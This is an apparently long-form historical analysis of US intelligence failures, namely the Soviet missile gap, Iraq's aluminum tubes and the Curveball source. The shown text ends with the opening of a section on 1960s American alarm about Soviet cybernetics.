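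The U-2, a high-altitude spy plane, had photographed the main test centers but not most of the places where the Soviet Union might base ICBMs, partly because President Eisenhower, facing Soviet protests, stopped flights over the Soviet Union for sixteen months at the height of the controversy. The flights ended after the Soviet Union shot down a U-2 on May 1, 1960. Gene Poteat, a retired CIA engineer, recalled at the JFK Library's 2011 forum, *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, that the CIA didn't have a single case officer in the Soviet Union at the time.

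The agencies therefore calculated what they could not observe, in one case from factory capacity. According to the CIA's technical annex to the June 1961 estimate, analysts had not found the plant that made the missile, but they judged that a single large plant could build 10 to 15 a month and so could have built 200 to 300 by mid-1961. The low end of the February 1960 forecast assumed one such plant, and the high end assumed two.

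The agencies also calculated that the Soviet Union could badly damage the bases of the Strategic Air Command, the American nuclear bomber force, with 400 to 500 launchers. They saw no sign of the crash program needed to build that many, so they assumed a smaller force that would still be a powerful threat. By August 1960 they had decided that such calculations depended too heavily on their assumptions to be a reliable guide. Yet the CIA's figure of 150 for mid-1961 was still within the old range.

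Soviet propaganda also influenced the analysis. In February 1959, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev claimed that his country had organized mass production of ICBMs. That June, according to Parkinson and Potter, the CIA's Edward Proctor and Roland Inlow accepted this as fact in a paper on Soviet statements. Khrushchev was bluffing, and he later told his son that what mattered was that Americans believed in Soviet power.

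### When missing evidence counts

Howard Stoertz, a CIA official who had worked on the estimates, wrote in a 1968 paper in the CIA history that the agencies had concluded their failure to find deployed missiles "could not be interpreted to mean absence of deployment". This rule was reasonable as a warning, because the Soviet Union moved missile equipment at night and gave its missile troops false postal addresses. American analysts did not firmly identify the Plesetsk site until a satellite mission in 1962.

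Applied strictly, however, the agencies' rule prevents anyone from learning that the missiles are not there. Suppose an official thinks it 90% likely that the Soviet Union is deploying ICBMs on a large scale, and that American collection has an 80% chance of finding some sign of such a program. If a search finds nothing, Bayes' theorem lowers her odds from 9 to 1 to 1.8 to 1, or 64%. If a second search, just as good and covering different ground, also finds nothing, the probability falls to about 26%. An official who follows the agencies' rule literally would stay at 90%.

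The dispute was about that 80%. Proctor and Inlow had asked American missile builders what a deployment involved. Inlow concluded that a force of 500 would need up to 500,000 construction workers, whose activity would be hard to miss. The Air Force answered that the missiles could be in the large areas no plane had photographed. The Army's intelligence chief came closest to the Bayesian argument in a footnote to the August 1960 estimate. He wrote that much of the direct evidence was negative and that rejecting it as insufficient led to "unrealistic over-estimation".

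### Would more experts have helped?

In February 1960 the CIA had the equivalent of only 10 to 12 full-time analysts working on Soviet ICBM deployment, according to Inlow, who headed the branch that studied Soviet missiles. He told the director, Allen Dulles, that doubling or tripling that number would probably not speed progress much over the next year or two. Inlow was defending his own branch, but his prediction held up. In April the CIA formed a task force of about 30 analysts under Proctor, who had done most of the work on the February estimate. Six months later, Proctor reported that there had been no major breakthrough and that he did not expect one.

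A much larger group also contributed to the estimates. Stoertz recorded that the CIA consulted 40 outside missile advisers in 1958–59 and regularly called on the Hyland panel. He noted that any agency on the board that approved the estimates could dissent. He also wrote that the agencies shared all their evidence, but in early 1960 an interagency committee had to demand that the Air Force hand over its list of suspected launch sites. It then evaluated about 95 locations and could not confirm any operational site outside the test range.

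The Hyland panel included people who built missiles for the Air Force, the Army, the Navy and private companies. When it met in August 1959, it noticed that the Soviet Union had carried out only 15 ICBM tests since the previous November, rather than the 20 to 30 the panel had expected. It correctly concluded that the program was proceeding at a deliberate pace. But it thought the Soviet Union could have 400 to 500 missiles operational by late 1962, several times the 91 launchers the Soviets had in mid-1963. The outside experts made the same mistake as the insiders because they heard the same briefings and knew the same American missile programs. By the formula for the effective number of opinions, forty such advisers may have been equivalent to only a few independent ones.

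The dissents followed the services' budget interests. A large Soviet missile force would justify more American bombers and missiles for the Air Force to operate, while a small one would leave more money for the Army and Navy. In February 1960, however, even the lowest estimate was 35 times too high, so an official who distrusted both sides and chose a middle figure would have been further off than one who believed the Army.

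Few people in the CIA or the Air Force took the low estimates seriously, according to Fred Kaplan, a journalist whose 1983 book on nuclear strategists supplies a chapter of Bird and Bird's volume. They suspected the budget motive, and they remembered that the head of naval intelligence had refused for years to believe that the Soviet Union had an atomic bomb.

The agencies did much better on medium-range missiles, which threatened mainly Europe. In June 1961 they estimated that the Soviet Union had 250 to 300 of these ready to launch, and the new evidence that summer confirmed the figure. They had good information on the production, training and deployment of those missiles, but they had not even found the factory that made the ICBM. Since the same community made both estimates, the contrast suggests that missing information harmed the ICBM estimates more than a shortage of experts did.

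Even so, better information would not have been enough, because the experts also shared an assumption. At the JFK Library forum, Kaplan said that nearly everyone in the intelligence community believed the Soviet Union wanted to be able to destroy American nuclear forces in a first strike. A dozen missiles would have been useless for that, so analysts hesitated to give such a low number even as the evidence pointed toward it.

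An earlier false alarm had shown how easily this assumption could persist despite contrary data. At an air show in 1955, the Soviet air force apparently flew the same ten bombers past the stands more than once, according to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*. By 1956 the agencies were predicting 500 long-range Soviet bombers. CIA economists, who were used to reading factory serial numbers, then studied the bombers' tail numbers and concluded that the plant built them in batches of five, not ten as the Air Force had assumed.

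Kaplan writes that the agencies abandoned the bomber forecast only after Sputnik, when they could suppose that the Soviet Union was building missiles instead. He says the Air Force then kept the number 500 but applied it to missiles. The agencies themselves called the 500 arbitrary, which fits his account but doesn't prove it. The economists did show that a new kind of expert could correct an estimate using evidence the government already had.

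### What the satellites showed

The CIA's Corona satellites, which photographed the Soviet Union from orbit and dropped the film back to earth, first succeeded in August 1960 on the fourteenth attempt. That one mission produced more usable photographs of the country than all 24 U-2 flights. A December mission took the first pictures of an ICBM site. In June and July 1961, better photographs revealed two ICBM complexes under construction and showed that many suspected sites were not ICBM sites. The agencies now had good coverage of more than half the territory where deployment was most likely.

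Other evidence supported this view. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, said in spring 1961 that Khrushchev's supposedly large ICBM force hardly existed. Analysts had also learned that the Soviet Union was testing a smaller, more practical missile. They concluded that Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few of the first type, which was too cumbersome to base in large numbers, while developing a successor.

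In September 1961 the Hyland panel decided that the Soviet Union had no more than 25 working launch pads. Only two members remained from the 1959 meeting, so the change in membership might partly explain the new verdict. But Proctor had led the work on the mistaken estimate of February 1960, and his task force also wrote the first report based on satellite photographs. Better evidence also helped the agencies forecast. In their September 1961 estimate, they forecast 75 to 125 launchers for mid-1963, and the true figure was 91. The Air Force still dissented, estimating about 50 launchers for mid-1961.

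### The 1960 election

The estimates were secret, but the public heard parts of them through leaks and testimony. In 1959 Defense Secretary Neil McElroy told Congress that the Soviet Union could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States. In January 1960 his successor, Thomas Gates, said there was no gap. He explained that the agencies had previously estimated what the Soviet Union could build, and now estimated what it would probably build. The new approach was better, but to skeptical senators the administration seemed to have changed it to get a smaller number.

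Senator Stuart Symington, a former Air Force secretary with presidential ambitions, had his own informant, Thomas Lanphier, who worked for Convair, the maker of the American Atlas ICBM. In August 1958 Lanphier told Dulles that the Soviet Union had tested far more ICBMs than the six the CIA had counted. An interagency committee searched for the additional tests and found none. It guessed that Lanphier's Air Force sources had included tests of shorter-range missiles in their count.

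The RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the Air Force, was also misinformed. After 1958 the CIA stopped giving the national estimates to contractors, so RAND's strategists got their Soviet missile numbers from the Air Force. To be cautious, they tested their conclusions against an attack by only 150 or 250 missiles, but they did not know that some agencies predicted 50. RAND had many capable analysts, but they all relied on the Air Force for these numbers, and their work made the missile gap intellectually respectable.

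John F. Kennedy made the gap a theme of his presidential campaign. In October 1960 he said on television that the Soviet Union would be "ahead of us in those very decisive weapons of war". Day recounts in *Of myths and missiles* that Dulles had briefed him on July 23, which disproves the story that Kennedy knew nothing until he took office. Day adds that CIA analysts believed there were no more than a dozen Soviet ICBMs. But at the time of the briefing, the agreed forecast was still 140 to 200 launchers by mid-1961, and a week later the CIA's own figure was 150. Kennedy could have warned of a gap using the official numbers. When he asked how American missiles compared, Dulles referred him to the Defense Department, because intelligence estimates covered only the Soviet side.

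When charges of a missile gap began in 1958, Eisenhower checked the estimators' record by asking an aide what had happened to the bomber gap. The aide reported that the agencies had based the bomber forecast on false assumptions about factories and production rates, so Eisenhower felt safe discounting the missile forecast. He was right, though one false alarm is weak evidence that the next is also false. He could not tell the public about the U-2 photographs that supported him.

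### The CIA's defense and its critics

Stoertz wrote his 1968 paper for the Director to use with the incoming administration. He conceded that the agencies had "grossly overestimated" the Soviet program. He argued that their estimates "contributed to the 'missile gap' crisis, but they did not cause it". He blamed the Soviet successes of 1957 and the public comparison of Soviet and American missile numbers. The intelligence agencies had neither made that comparison nor published their estimates.

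Critics answer that the comparison relied on the estimates for its Soviet number. Kaplan argues that the original figure of 500 had no solid evidence behind it. In the Arms Control Association article, Thielmann points to the motives of the Air Force, which gained from high estimates, and the Democrats, who gained from quoting them. He says each reinforced the other, and notes that governments often get such judgments from organizations that would profit if the threat were real.

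Stoertz is right that there would probably have been no panic without Sputnik, and that politicians chose the most alarming figures available. His defense of the agencies is weakest for December 1957, when they put an arbitrary figure of 500 missiles into a formal estimate and attached dates to it. For the next two years, anyone who wanted to frighten Congress could cite that estimate.

### What one declassified case can settle

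The missile gap shows that a large community with outside advisers and recorded dissents can still make a gross error. It doesn't show that size makes no difference, because a community twice as large might have included someone who, like the economists studying the bombers' tail numbers, saw the answer in data already on file. In June 1961, before the decisive photographs, the Army and Navy put the Soviet force at no more than a few launchers, so the evidence did allow a nearly correct answer. It is unclear from the documents whether they reached it by better reasoning or because it suited their budgets.

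Satellite photographs could settle whether there was a missile gap because launch sites are large and stay in one place. Satellites can also photograph a data center, but the photographs don't show how good a model a company has trained there.

The CIA also chose which documents to release for a volume subtitled *Resolving the Missile Gap with Technology*, and it withheld some material. Stoertz's paper includes a passage on why the correction came so suddenly in 1961, but in the published copy the censor's deletions begin where he starts to list the reasons.

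## Iraq's aluminum tubes and the source called Curveball

US intelligence agencies underestimated Iraq's weapons programs in 1990, and their memory of that mistake helped to produce an overestimate, like the missile gap, in 2002. In October of that year, they wrote in a National Intelligence Estimate that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons program and already had chemical and biological weapons. After the invasion of March 2003, American searchers found no substantial stockpiles and no active program to make such weapons.

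The record on Iraq is fuller than the one the CIA released on Soviet missiles, because two outside bodies read the secret files and interviewed the analysts. The Senate Intelligence Committee published its *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* in 2004. The WMD Commission's *Report to the President of the United States* (2005), addressed to George W. Bush, describes the agencies as "dead wrong" in almost all their prewar judgments about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction.

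Two of the estimate's most alarming judgments depended on a few people. The nuclear judgment rested mainly on how one CIA centrifuge analyst and two Army rocket analysts interpreted some aluminum tubes. The biological judgment rested almost entirely on the claims of an Iraqi refugee code-named Curveball, whom the CIA first questioned a year after the invasion.

### The surprise of 1991

In November 1990, shortly before the Gulf War, the agencies judged that Iraq would probably not have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s. They based this on having detected no formal, coordinated weapons program. After the war they learned that Iraq had run a large one and had tried several ways of enriching uranium. According to *Case Study*, the Commission's chapter on Iraq, the agencies had also underestimated the country's biological weapons. Before the war they thought Iraq might have made up to 1,000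 liters of biological agent. In 1995, after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected, Iraq admitted to making 30,165 liters.

Analysts concluded, correctly, that Iraq was good at hiding weapons programs. Their estimates for the rest of the 1990s were still careful. They judged that Iraq would need five to seven years to make the material for a bomb once it restarted work, and they had no firm evidence that it had. The departure of United Nations inspectors at the end of 1998 gave Iraq an opportunity to restart, but in December 2000 the agencies still saw no major steps. By 2002, as the National Intelligence Council later recorded, analysts feared that "they may again be facing a surprise similar to the one in 1991".

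One missed program is a good reason to think a second more likely, but it is not evidence of whether a particular metal tube was meant for a centrifuge or a rocket. The agencies had the means to answer that question.

### What the tubes were for

In early 2001 the agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy 60,000 tubes of a very strong aluminum alloy called 7075-T6. Each was 900 millimeters long and 81 millimeters across, with walls 3.3 millimeters thick. Such a tube might serve as the body of a small rocket or as the rotor of a gas centrifuge, which spins uranium gas so fast that the heavier atoms drift toward the wall, gradually separating out the kind of uranium a bomb needs.

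UN resolutions barred Iraq from importing such tubes for either purpose, so its secrecy about the order didn't favor one explanation over the other. The secrecy was also limited. *Iraq's Aluminum Tubes* (Albright 2003) traces the order from a Baghdad trader to a company in Jordan, which looked for suppliers on the internet, and then to a factory in China. Jordan seized the first shipment of about 2,000 tubes in mid-2001.

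The CIA first assessed the tubes on April 10, 2001, writing that they had little use except in uranium enrichment. The Senate Intelligence Committee found that this assessment rested largely on the work of one centrifuge analyst at WINPAC, the CIA's center for weapons analysis. The Energy Department, which developed America's own centrifuges, disagreed the next day. Its analysts pointed out that the tubes were half as wide as the centrifuge Iraq had tested in 1990, and that haggling over price with several suppliers looked more like an ordinary military purchase than a secret bomb project. They admitted they had not found a weapon with those exact dimensions.

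By May 9 they had found one. Iraq had long made an 81-millimeter rocket, the Nasser 81, from tubes with the same diameter and wall thickness, and had told inspectors about it. Iraq had 160,000 of the tubes in stock in 1989 and 66,737 in 1996. Within about a month of the first CIA paper, one part of the government had the correct answer and the documents to support it.

The performance of the tubes and the size of the order also supported the Energy Department's view. Oak Ridge National Laboratory tested the tubes for the CIA and found that they could enrich uranium, but poorly. The carbon-fiber centrifuges Iraq had built with German help before 1991 had four to five times the capacity. To make one nuclear device a year from the aluminum tubes, Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 centrifuges. It was trying to buy enough tubes for 100,000 to 150,000, which could have produced material for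 eight to ten devices a year. No country pursuing a bomb in secret had ever run so many centrifuges. Some CIA officials, Albright reports, took the size of the order as a sign that Iraq was well along in its plans. But an order ten times larger than a first bomb required was more likely meant for something else, and a rocket factory that once had 160,000 tubes in stock could easily use them.

Iraq was paying an ordinary price for the tubes, or a low one. The agencies wrote in the estimate that it had paid up to $17.50 a tube, and they treated its willingness to pay so much as a sign of a high-priority project. But an American manufacturer quoted the Energy Department $19.27 for tubes without the tight tolerances Iraq wanted, and the contract price in 2001 was about $15, by Albright's account.

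The tight tolerances were the CIA's best evidence that the tubes were for centrifuges. Iraq had specified the dimensions so precisely that even the Energy Department thought the demand excessive for a rocket. But the specification was still looser than a centrifuge normally needs, and Iraq would have had to machine the tubes heavily before they could spin, which would have wasted the precision. The department suggested that inexperienced engineers who copy a foreign design often demand more accuracy than they need. After the invasion, Iraqis gave a similar explanation to the Iraq Survey Group, which searched for the weapons. They said the rockets had been scattering, a demanding boss wanted quick results, and the engineers tightened the specifications in the hope that it would help.

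CIA analysts also argued that Iraq had once built a centrifuge with thick aluminum rotors and might have gone back to a poor design that it could make without foreign help. That was possible, but it would have meant abandoning a much better design, while the rocket explanation required nothing unusual.

### How one mistake acquired four supporters

The Army's National Ground Intelligence Center (NGIC) was responsible for assessing foreign rockets. In 2001 its analysts judged that the tubes would make poor rocket bodies, partly because the walls were about twice as thick as those of the small rockets they knew. The Nasser 81's walls were exactly as thick as the tubes'. NGIC's two main rocket analysts told the Commission that they had not known the Nasser 81's dimensions. They said they had no access to the inspectors' records and had never received the August 2001 paper in which the Energy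 Department published the figures. They were used to studying Soviet weapons. They also thought the alloy unusual for a rocket, although manufacturers in Russia, Switzerland and twelve other countries used it.

CIA analysts became more confident in their own view because NGIC agreed with it, but they should not have. Analysts unfamiliar with the Nasser 81 rocket would have called the tubes unsuitable for rockets whether or not Iraq meant them for the Nasser 81, so their verdict was not evidence about what the tubes were for. A CIA officer suggested looking up the specifications of the Medusa, the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied. The CIA rejected the idea in early September 2002 on the grounds that it had already judged the tubes to be for centrifuges.

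The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) also appeared to support the CIA's view of the tubes. In August 2001 its analysts called a CIA presentation on them "very compelling" and repeated its claim that a well-known 1950s centrifuge, designed by the German scientist Gernot Zippe, had walls 2.8 millimeters thick, close to the 3.3 millimeters of Iraq's tubes. The Senate Intelligence Committee found that the walls in all of Zippe's designs were less than 1 millimeter thick, so the DIA had based its agreement partly on a CIA error.

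The CIA then asked outside contractors for a technical opinion and gave them its own files, including NGIC's analysis, on September 16, 2002. The contractors reported the next day that the tubes suited centrifuges and did not seem to suit rockets. They told the committee that they had discussed the data with no other agency.

The CIA, the DIA, the Army's rocket experts and a team of contractors were now on the same side, but most of that agreement came from one analyst's reading of old centrifuge designs and two analysts' incomplete knowledge of rockets. Outsiders had little chance to find this out. From July 2001 to July 2002 the CIA wrote at least nine more papers on the tubes, but it sent most of them only to senior policymakers, so analysts at other agencies never saw those. It published no detailed explanation of its reasoning until August 2002. George Tenet, the Director of Central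 Intelligence, testified that he did not learn of the dispute until mid-September, almost a year and a half after it began. That month an administration official told a newspaper that the best experts at laboratories like Oak Ridge supported the CIA, but Energy Department officials told the committee that the vast majority of them did not.

### The estimate of October 2002

On September 9, 2002, Senator Richard Durbin asked for a National Intelligence Estimate within three weeks. The drafters took most of the passage on the tubes from a CIA paper. On September 25 the agencies held one long meeting instead of the usual several. NGIC did not attend. The standing committee of nuclear specialists that could have examined the tubes never met on the question, despite several attempts to convene it.

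At the meeting, the NSA and the agency that analyzes satellite images, neither of which specializes in centrifuges or rockets, sided with the CIA and the DIA. The Energy Department and the State Department's intelligence bureau, INR, dissented and said the tubes were more likely meant for rockets. Like the NSA and the imagery agency, INR deferred to others on the technical question, but to the Energy Department's experts, who knew the subject.

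A senior official complained to the Commission that in this process the FBI "has the same vote as the DOE" (the Department of Energy). Under the rule that weights votes by accuracy, the Energy Department's vote should have counted for much more on centrifuges. But a policymaker who followed the designated experts would still have been stuck, because the centrifuge experts said the tubes were poorly suited to centrifuges and the rocket experts said the same about rockets. To break the deadlock, somebody had to ask the rocket experts which rocket they had compared the tubes with.

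The estimate's wording also hid a disagreement about evidence. "Most agencies" agreed, with moderate confidence, that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program, and only INR refused. The CIA and the DIA later said they would not have reached this conclusion without the tubes. The Energy Department rejected the tubes as evidence but reached the same conclusion from Iraq's attempts to buy magnets and machinery, its treatment of nuclear scientists, activity at suspect sites, and reports that it had sought uranium from Niger. No other agency gave the Niger reports much weight, and they turned out to rest on forged documents. A careful reader of the estimate could learn that the Energy Department doubted the tubes, but could not easily see that each side thought the other's main argument too weak, and that their agreement therefore added almost no support for the conclusion.

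The agencies also protected their theory from contrary evidence. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, NGIC and the CIA called this a cover story. They took Iraq's denial as confirmation, as they would have an admission. This went further than the reasoning of the missile-gap years, when analysts only declined to treat missing evidence as a sign that the Soviets had not deployed missiles.

### One man and a hundred reports

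Curveball was an Iraqi chemical engineer who sought asylum in Germany. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a 'Curveball'*, German intelligence questioned him and passed the results to the DIA, but would not let the Americans question him, saying he would refuse to speak to them. Between January 2000 and September 2001, the DIA circulated almost 100 reports in which he described mobile laboratories that made biological weapons and moved around to avoid inspectors.

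The agencies' language became more certain as Curveball's reports spread. In December 2000 they wrote that a single credible source suggested Iraq had produced biological agents, and that they could not confirm it. In October 2001 WINPAC judged that Iraq was continuing to produce at least three biological agents. In September 2002 Tenet told senators "we know" that Iraq could make them in mobile units, and in October the agencies wrote with high confidence that Iraq "has" biological weapons. They attributed the mobile laboratories to multiple sources, of which there were four.

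| Source | Reports on mobile laboratories | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Curveball | almost 100 | the CIA recalled them all as fabricated in May 2004 |
| A second asylum seeker | 1 | he contradicted his own story in October 2003 |
| A source from the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group | 1 | the DIA had declared him a fabricator in May 2002 |
| A fourth source | 1 | US agencies never learned who had supplied the information |

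The DIA had warned that the exile group's source was a fabricator, but it did not withdraw his report or attach the warning to it. Analysts reading the report had to remember the warning and recognize that the unnamed source was the same man. They began using his report again two months later. The report appeared in the October estimate and then in Secretary of State Colin Powell's speech to the UN Security Council on February 5, 2003.

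Curveball also influenced judgments on weapons he had never mentioned. A senior chemical weapons analyst told the Commission that he and his colleagues had been "drifting" toward the view that Iraq had little left. Curveball's reports reversed that drift, because the analysts reasoned that a country hiding a biological program was probably hiding a chemical one too. An official who saw high confidence in both judgments might have taken each as support for the other, without knowing that the chemical judgment rested partly on the biological one.

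### Who doubted him, and where the doubts stopped

Doubts about Curveball began early. In May 2000 a Defense Department officer working at the CIA met him to check for signs of the biological accident he claimed to have survived. The examination was inconclusive, but the officer noticed that he was badly hung over and spoke excellent English, although the Germans had said he spoke none. In early 2001 the Germans reported that he was "out of control" and that they could not find him. That year satellite images showed a wall across the route he had described for the trucks. Analysts discounted this, guessing that Iraq had put up a temporary structure to fool the satellites. In April 2002 another foreign intelligence service told the CIA that it was inclined to believe much of his story, but that some of his behavior was typical of fabricators.

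In September or October 2002, the head of the CIA division that dealt with German intelligence had lunch with its representative and asked for access to Curveball. By the division chief's account, the representative replied that Curveball was crazy and perhaps a fabricator, and that his service would deny this if anyone asked. The division chief passed the warning to his superiors, his staff and other parts of the CIA. He said he did not think the warning very important at the time, because he assumed that many other sources supported the case and could not imagine that Curveball was the only one.

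On December 19 the two sides met in front of an assistant to the CIA's deputy director, John McLaughlin. A senior officer from the division argued that nobody had properly vetted Curveball, and that his memory had improved while he needed help with resettlement and faded once he had his papers. A WINPAC biological weapons analyst answered that his reports were detailed, technically accurate and backed by another source. The analyst won the argument, and the assistant later explained that she was the "master" of the case and that he had looked to her for answers. In his summary of the meeting, he wrote first that the US agencies had judged Curveball credible after an exhaustive review, and left the doubts for the end.

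Her reasons were weaker than they sounded. American contractors had confirmed that the laboratory design would work, and other intelligence had confirmed that buildings stood where Curveball said they did. This showed at most that he knew some engineering and had been there. An engineer who was lying would probably have passed both tests. The other source had supplied only one report.

The doubts about Curveball did not get past the CIA's leadership. The division chief says he told McLaughlin before Powell's speech that Curveball might be a fabricator, and that McLaughlin answered, "Oh my! I hope that's not true." McLaughlin does not remember any such meeting. The division chief also says he warned Tenet by telephone the night before the speech, which Tenet denies. The Commission could not settle who was right but was confident that some version of the doubts reached McLaughlin. It observed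 that the criticism became milder when people wrote it down and as it moved up the hierarchy. It found no evidence that anybody told Powell about the doubts, though he had spent days trying to remove doubtful claims from his text.

Each group left it to another to check whether Curveball was reliable. The DIA's human intelligence service called itself a mere conduit and thought that analysts validated a source by believing him. Analysts checked only whether his story was technically possible. They called him "credible" in the estimate on that basis, though an ordinary reader would take the word to mean trustworthy. One operations officer recalls that when she and her colleagues objected, the head of operations told her that analysts should decide. More specialists would not have helped much under this arrangement. Many of the people with doubts did not know how much depended on Curveball,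 and the few at WINPAC who knew about both the doubts and the dependence believed him.

After the invasion, WINPAC's own analysts went to Iraq and found Curveball's former supervisors, who said that he had lost his job in 1995, the year he claimed the secret program began. Travel records showed that he was abroad in 1998, when he claimed to have witnessed an accident that killed twelve people. Two trailers that the CIA had announced as mobile weapons plants were almost certainly for making hydrogen. When CIA officers finally questioned him in March 2004, he could not explain why satellite images showed a wall blocking the route he said the trailers used. They concluded that he had probably invented the story to get permanent asylum.

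### Repetition in the president's briefing

Every morning the CIA gave the president and a few senior officials a set of short articles called the President's Daily Brief. The WMD Commission concluded that these briefings overstated the case against Iraq through "attention-grabbing headlines and repetition of questionable data". According to the commission's Iraq chapter, Curveball's claims produced one article after another, and readers who saw the same subject day after day got the impression that evidence was accumulating, even when everything came from one source. An official who treats each article as new evidence makes the same error as in the earlier example of the four documents, but with far more copies.

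Readers' questions made this worse. When one official asked for more on a topic, the CIA often answered with another article in the same format, which the other readers also received. A few curious officials could therefore prompt many articles on Iraqi laboratories, and colleagues who had not asked the questions saw only that the CIA kept returning to the subject. The articles also cited multiple sources without explaining that nearly all the information came from one of them.

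The CIA described its human sources so vaguely that its own analysts usually could not tell from a series of reports whether several people had said the same thing or one person had said it several times.

At a meeting in 2001, every foreign service taking part judged the core of Curveball's reporting reliable, and the CIA's summary of December 2002 listed this among the reasons to trust him. But the services were all assessing the same man's statements. The Commission thought that sharing intelligence without details of who the sources were helped to explain why Western services agreed so widely about Iraq's weapons.

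### Error, pressure or a reasonable inference

People who have studied the estimate agree that it was wrong but disagree about why. The Commission blamed poor collection and analysis. It asked the analysts in detail about political pressure, and all of them said it had never changed their judgments. The CIA's ombudsman for such complaints had reached the same conclusion after confidential interviews. The Commission found that the approaching war and the widespread belief that Saddam had weapons made analysts too willing to accept dubious evidence, but it did not call this politicization.

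Cirincione (2005), in *You Can't Handle the Truth*, called the Commission's work half a report. His best argument is that the same managers, using the same methods, had written cautious and more accurate estimates from 1998 to 2001, so bad methods alone cannot explain why the claims leaped in 2002. An earlier study by his institution, the Carnegie Endowment, excerpted in its *Intelligence Failures* (2004), concluded more carefully that the same leap "suggests, but does not prove" undue influence.

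The dates only partly support him. The agencies raised their estimate of the biological threat in 2000, and the CIA decided in April 2001 that the tubes were for centrifuges, both long before the White House campaigned for war. NGIC's analysts did not overlook the Nasser 81 to please anyone. But politics can explain why the agencies grew more certain. In December 2001 they wrote only that recent purchases suggested Iraq might be preparing to resume enrichment. Ten months later they wrote that Iraq was rebuilding its program, although most of the evidence on the tubes was by then more than a year old.

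The Commission's own report contains other evidence of pressure. In May 2002 the White House asked the National Intelligence Council for a public paper on Iraq's weapons, four months before anyone requested the secret estimate that such a paper would normally draw on. When officials later made the two texts match, they dropped phrases such as "we assess" from the estimate's main conclusions. A former senior intelligence officer said that the Energy Department's position made sense "politically but not substantively", and the department's own analyst conceded that the department had not wanted to say before the war that Iraq was not rebuilding its nuclear program. He also denied that anyone had pressured the department. Prados, in *PR Push for Iraq War Preceded Intelligence Findings*, compared drafts of the American and British public papers and concluded that the two governments had worked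 together to build support for the invasion.

Paul Pillar, the National Intelligence Officer for the Near East and South Asia from 2000 to 2005, argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2006 that the administration used intelligence to justify a decision it had already made. He described the pressure as mostly indirect. Analysts knew which answers their readers wanted, and officials kept asking for more on the subjects that helped their case. The political scientist Joshua Rovner argued more generally in *Fixing the Facts* (2011) that leaders pressure intelligence agencies after publicly committing themselves to a policy that still faces opposition at home. This fits the autumn of 2002, when Bush needed votes in Congress. Pillar had earlier told the staff of the Commission, which identifies him only by his post, that a "zeitgeist" had surrounded the work but had not dictated its conclusions, and that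 he did not see how analysts could have reached a different view on the intelligence they had.

The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010) that the most plausible inference was that Saddam was hiding something. Saddam had used chemical weapons, had hidden programs before, and had obstructed inspectors even though this did enormous harm to his country. Jervis thought better analysis would have made the agencies less certain without reversing their conclusion. He doubted that political pressure explained the error, because the intelligence services of countries that opposed the war held similar beliefs, and because American analysts resisted the White House on Iraq's supposed ties to al-Qaeda, where the pressure was strongest.

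Jervis best explains why almost everyone suspected Iraq, and the Commission called the suspicion reasonable. Only a handful of Saddam's advisers knew about some of his decisions to stop weapons work. But a plausible suspicion cannot justify what the agencies wrote about the tubes, because the Energy Department had identified a rocket that used matching tubes by May 2001. The agreement among allied services is also weaker evidence than it looks if many of them were relying on Curveball's reports. Without him, at least part of the estimate might have changed direction, because the chemical weapons analysts had been moving toward the correct answer. Several Iraqi sources had said before the war that the weapons no longer existed. One explained that Saddam would never admit it, because doing so in the Middle East would be suicide. The agencies' officers took such statements for disinformation.

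Cirincione gave most weight to what happened to two WINPAC analysts after the war. In late 2003 one of them reported, based on his work in Iraq, that Curveball had lied. His office director accused him of "making waves" and being biased, and managers then asked him to leave the center. They also told a chemical weapons analyst who had pressed for a reassessment to leave. These removals cannot have caused an error made a year earlier, but they show how the center could treat analysts who were right at an awkward time. Managers delayed the retreat from Curveball partly because they worried about how it would look to the CIA's leaders and to "downtown". The problem extended beyond Iraq. In an April 2004 survey, 17% of WINPAC's analysts said that some managers with strong views made it hard to publish opposing ones. Across the CIA's analytic directorate the figure was 23%.

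Neither inquiry could fully examine the White House's role. Bush's order did not authorize the Commission to investigate how policymakers used the intelligence, so it interviewed several of them but asked only how the agencies had reached and communicated their judgments. The White House refused to let the Senate committee see the relevant daily briefs.

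## Earlier alarms about rivals' AI: the Soviet Union and Japan

American officials first became alarmed about a rival's AI in 1962, when they had little to go on except what Soviet scientists had published about their plans. Twenty years later, another published plan alarmed them about Japan. Both times, many of the people who knew enough to judge the plans could expect more research money if officials took the threat seriously. The plans were also harder to check than Soviet missile sites or Iraq's weapons. Outsiders eventually learned the truth about those because satellites could photograph the sites and inspectors could search Iraq.

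### The cybernetics scare

Soviet scientists did their AI research under the heading of *cybernetics*, the science of control and communication in animals and machines that the American mathematician Norbert Wiener proposed in 1948. Under Stalin, the Soviet press called it a pseudo-science. After Stalin's death, Soviet enthusiasts applied it to almost everything, including the economy, which they wanted to manage through a national network of computer centers. In October 1961, their council at the Academy of Sciences published the book *Cybernetics in the Service of Communism*. The Communist Party's new program, adopted the same month, listed cybernetics among the sciences that would help build communism.

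The historian Slava Gerovitch describes the American reaction to Soviet cybernetics in *The Cybernetics Scare and the Origins of the Internet* (Baltic Worlds, 2009). The CIA created a special branch to study Soviet cybernetics, and John J. Ford led its task force on the subject. On October 15, 1962, Ford spoke to Attorney General Robert Kennedy and other senior officials at the home of Defense Secretary Robert McNamara. His talk on the "serious threat to the United States and Western Society" broke off when news arrived that the Soviet Union had put missiles in Cuba.

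Several of Ford's listeners asked to hear more, even during the missile crisis. On October 17 he sent a summary to Arthur Schlesinger, the historian and special assistant to President Kennedy. Ford wrote as a private citizen because the CIA had taken no official position. He warned that the Communist countries had a program to win the Cold War through cybernetics and that the United States had no such program.

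Three days later Schlesinger wrote to Robert Kennedy that the "all-out Soviet commitment to cybernetics" would give Moscow "a tremendous advantage". He thought that by 1970 the Soviet Union might have whole groups of industries run by self-teaching computers, and he concluded that if Americans went on neglecting cybernetics, "we are finished". In November he raised the matter with the president, who asked his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, for a panel to compare the two countries' work. One analyst's unofficial opinion had reached the president in about six weeks through Schlesinger, a historian who had no means of checking it.

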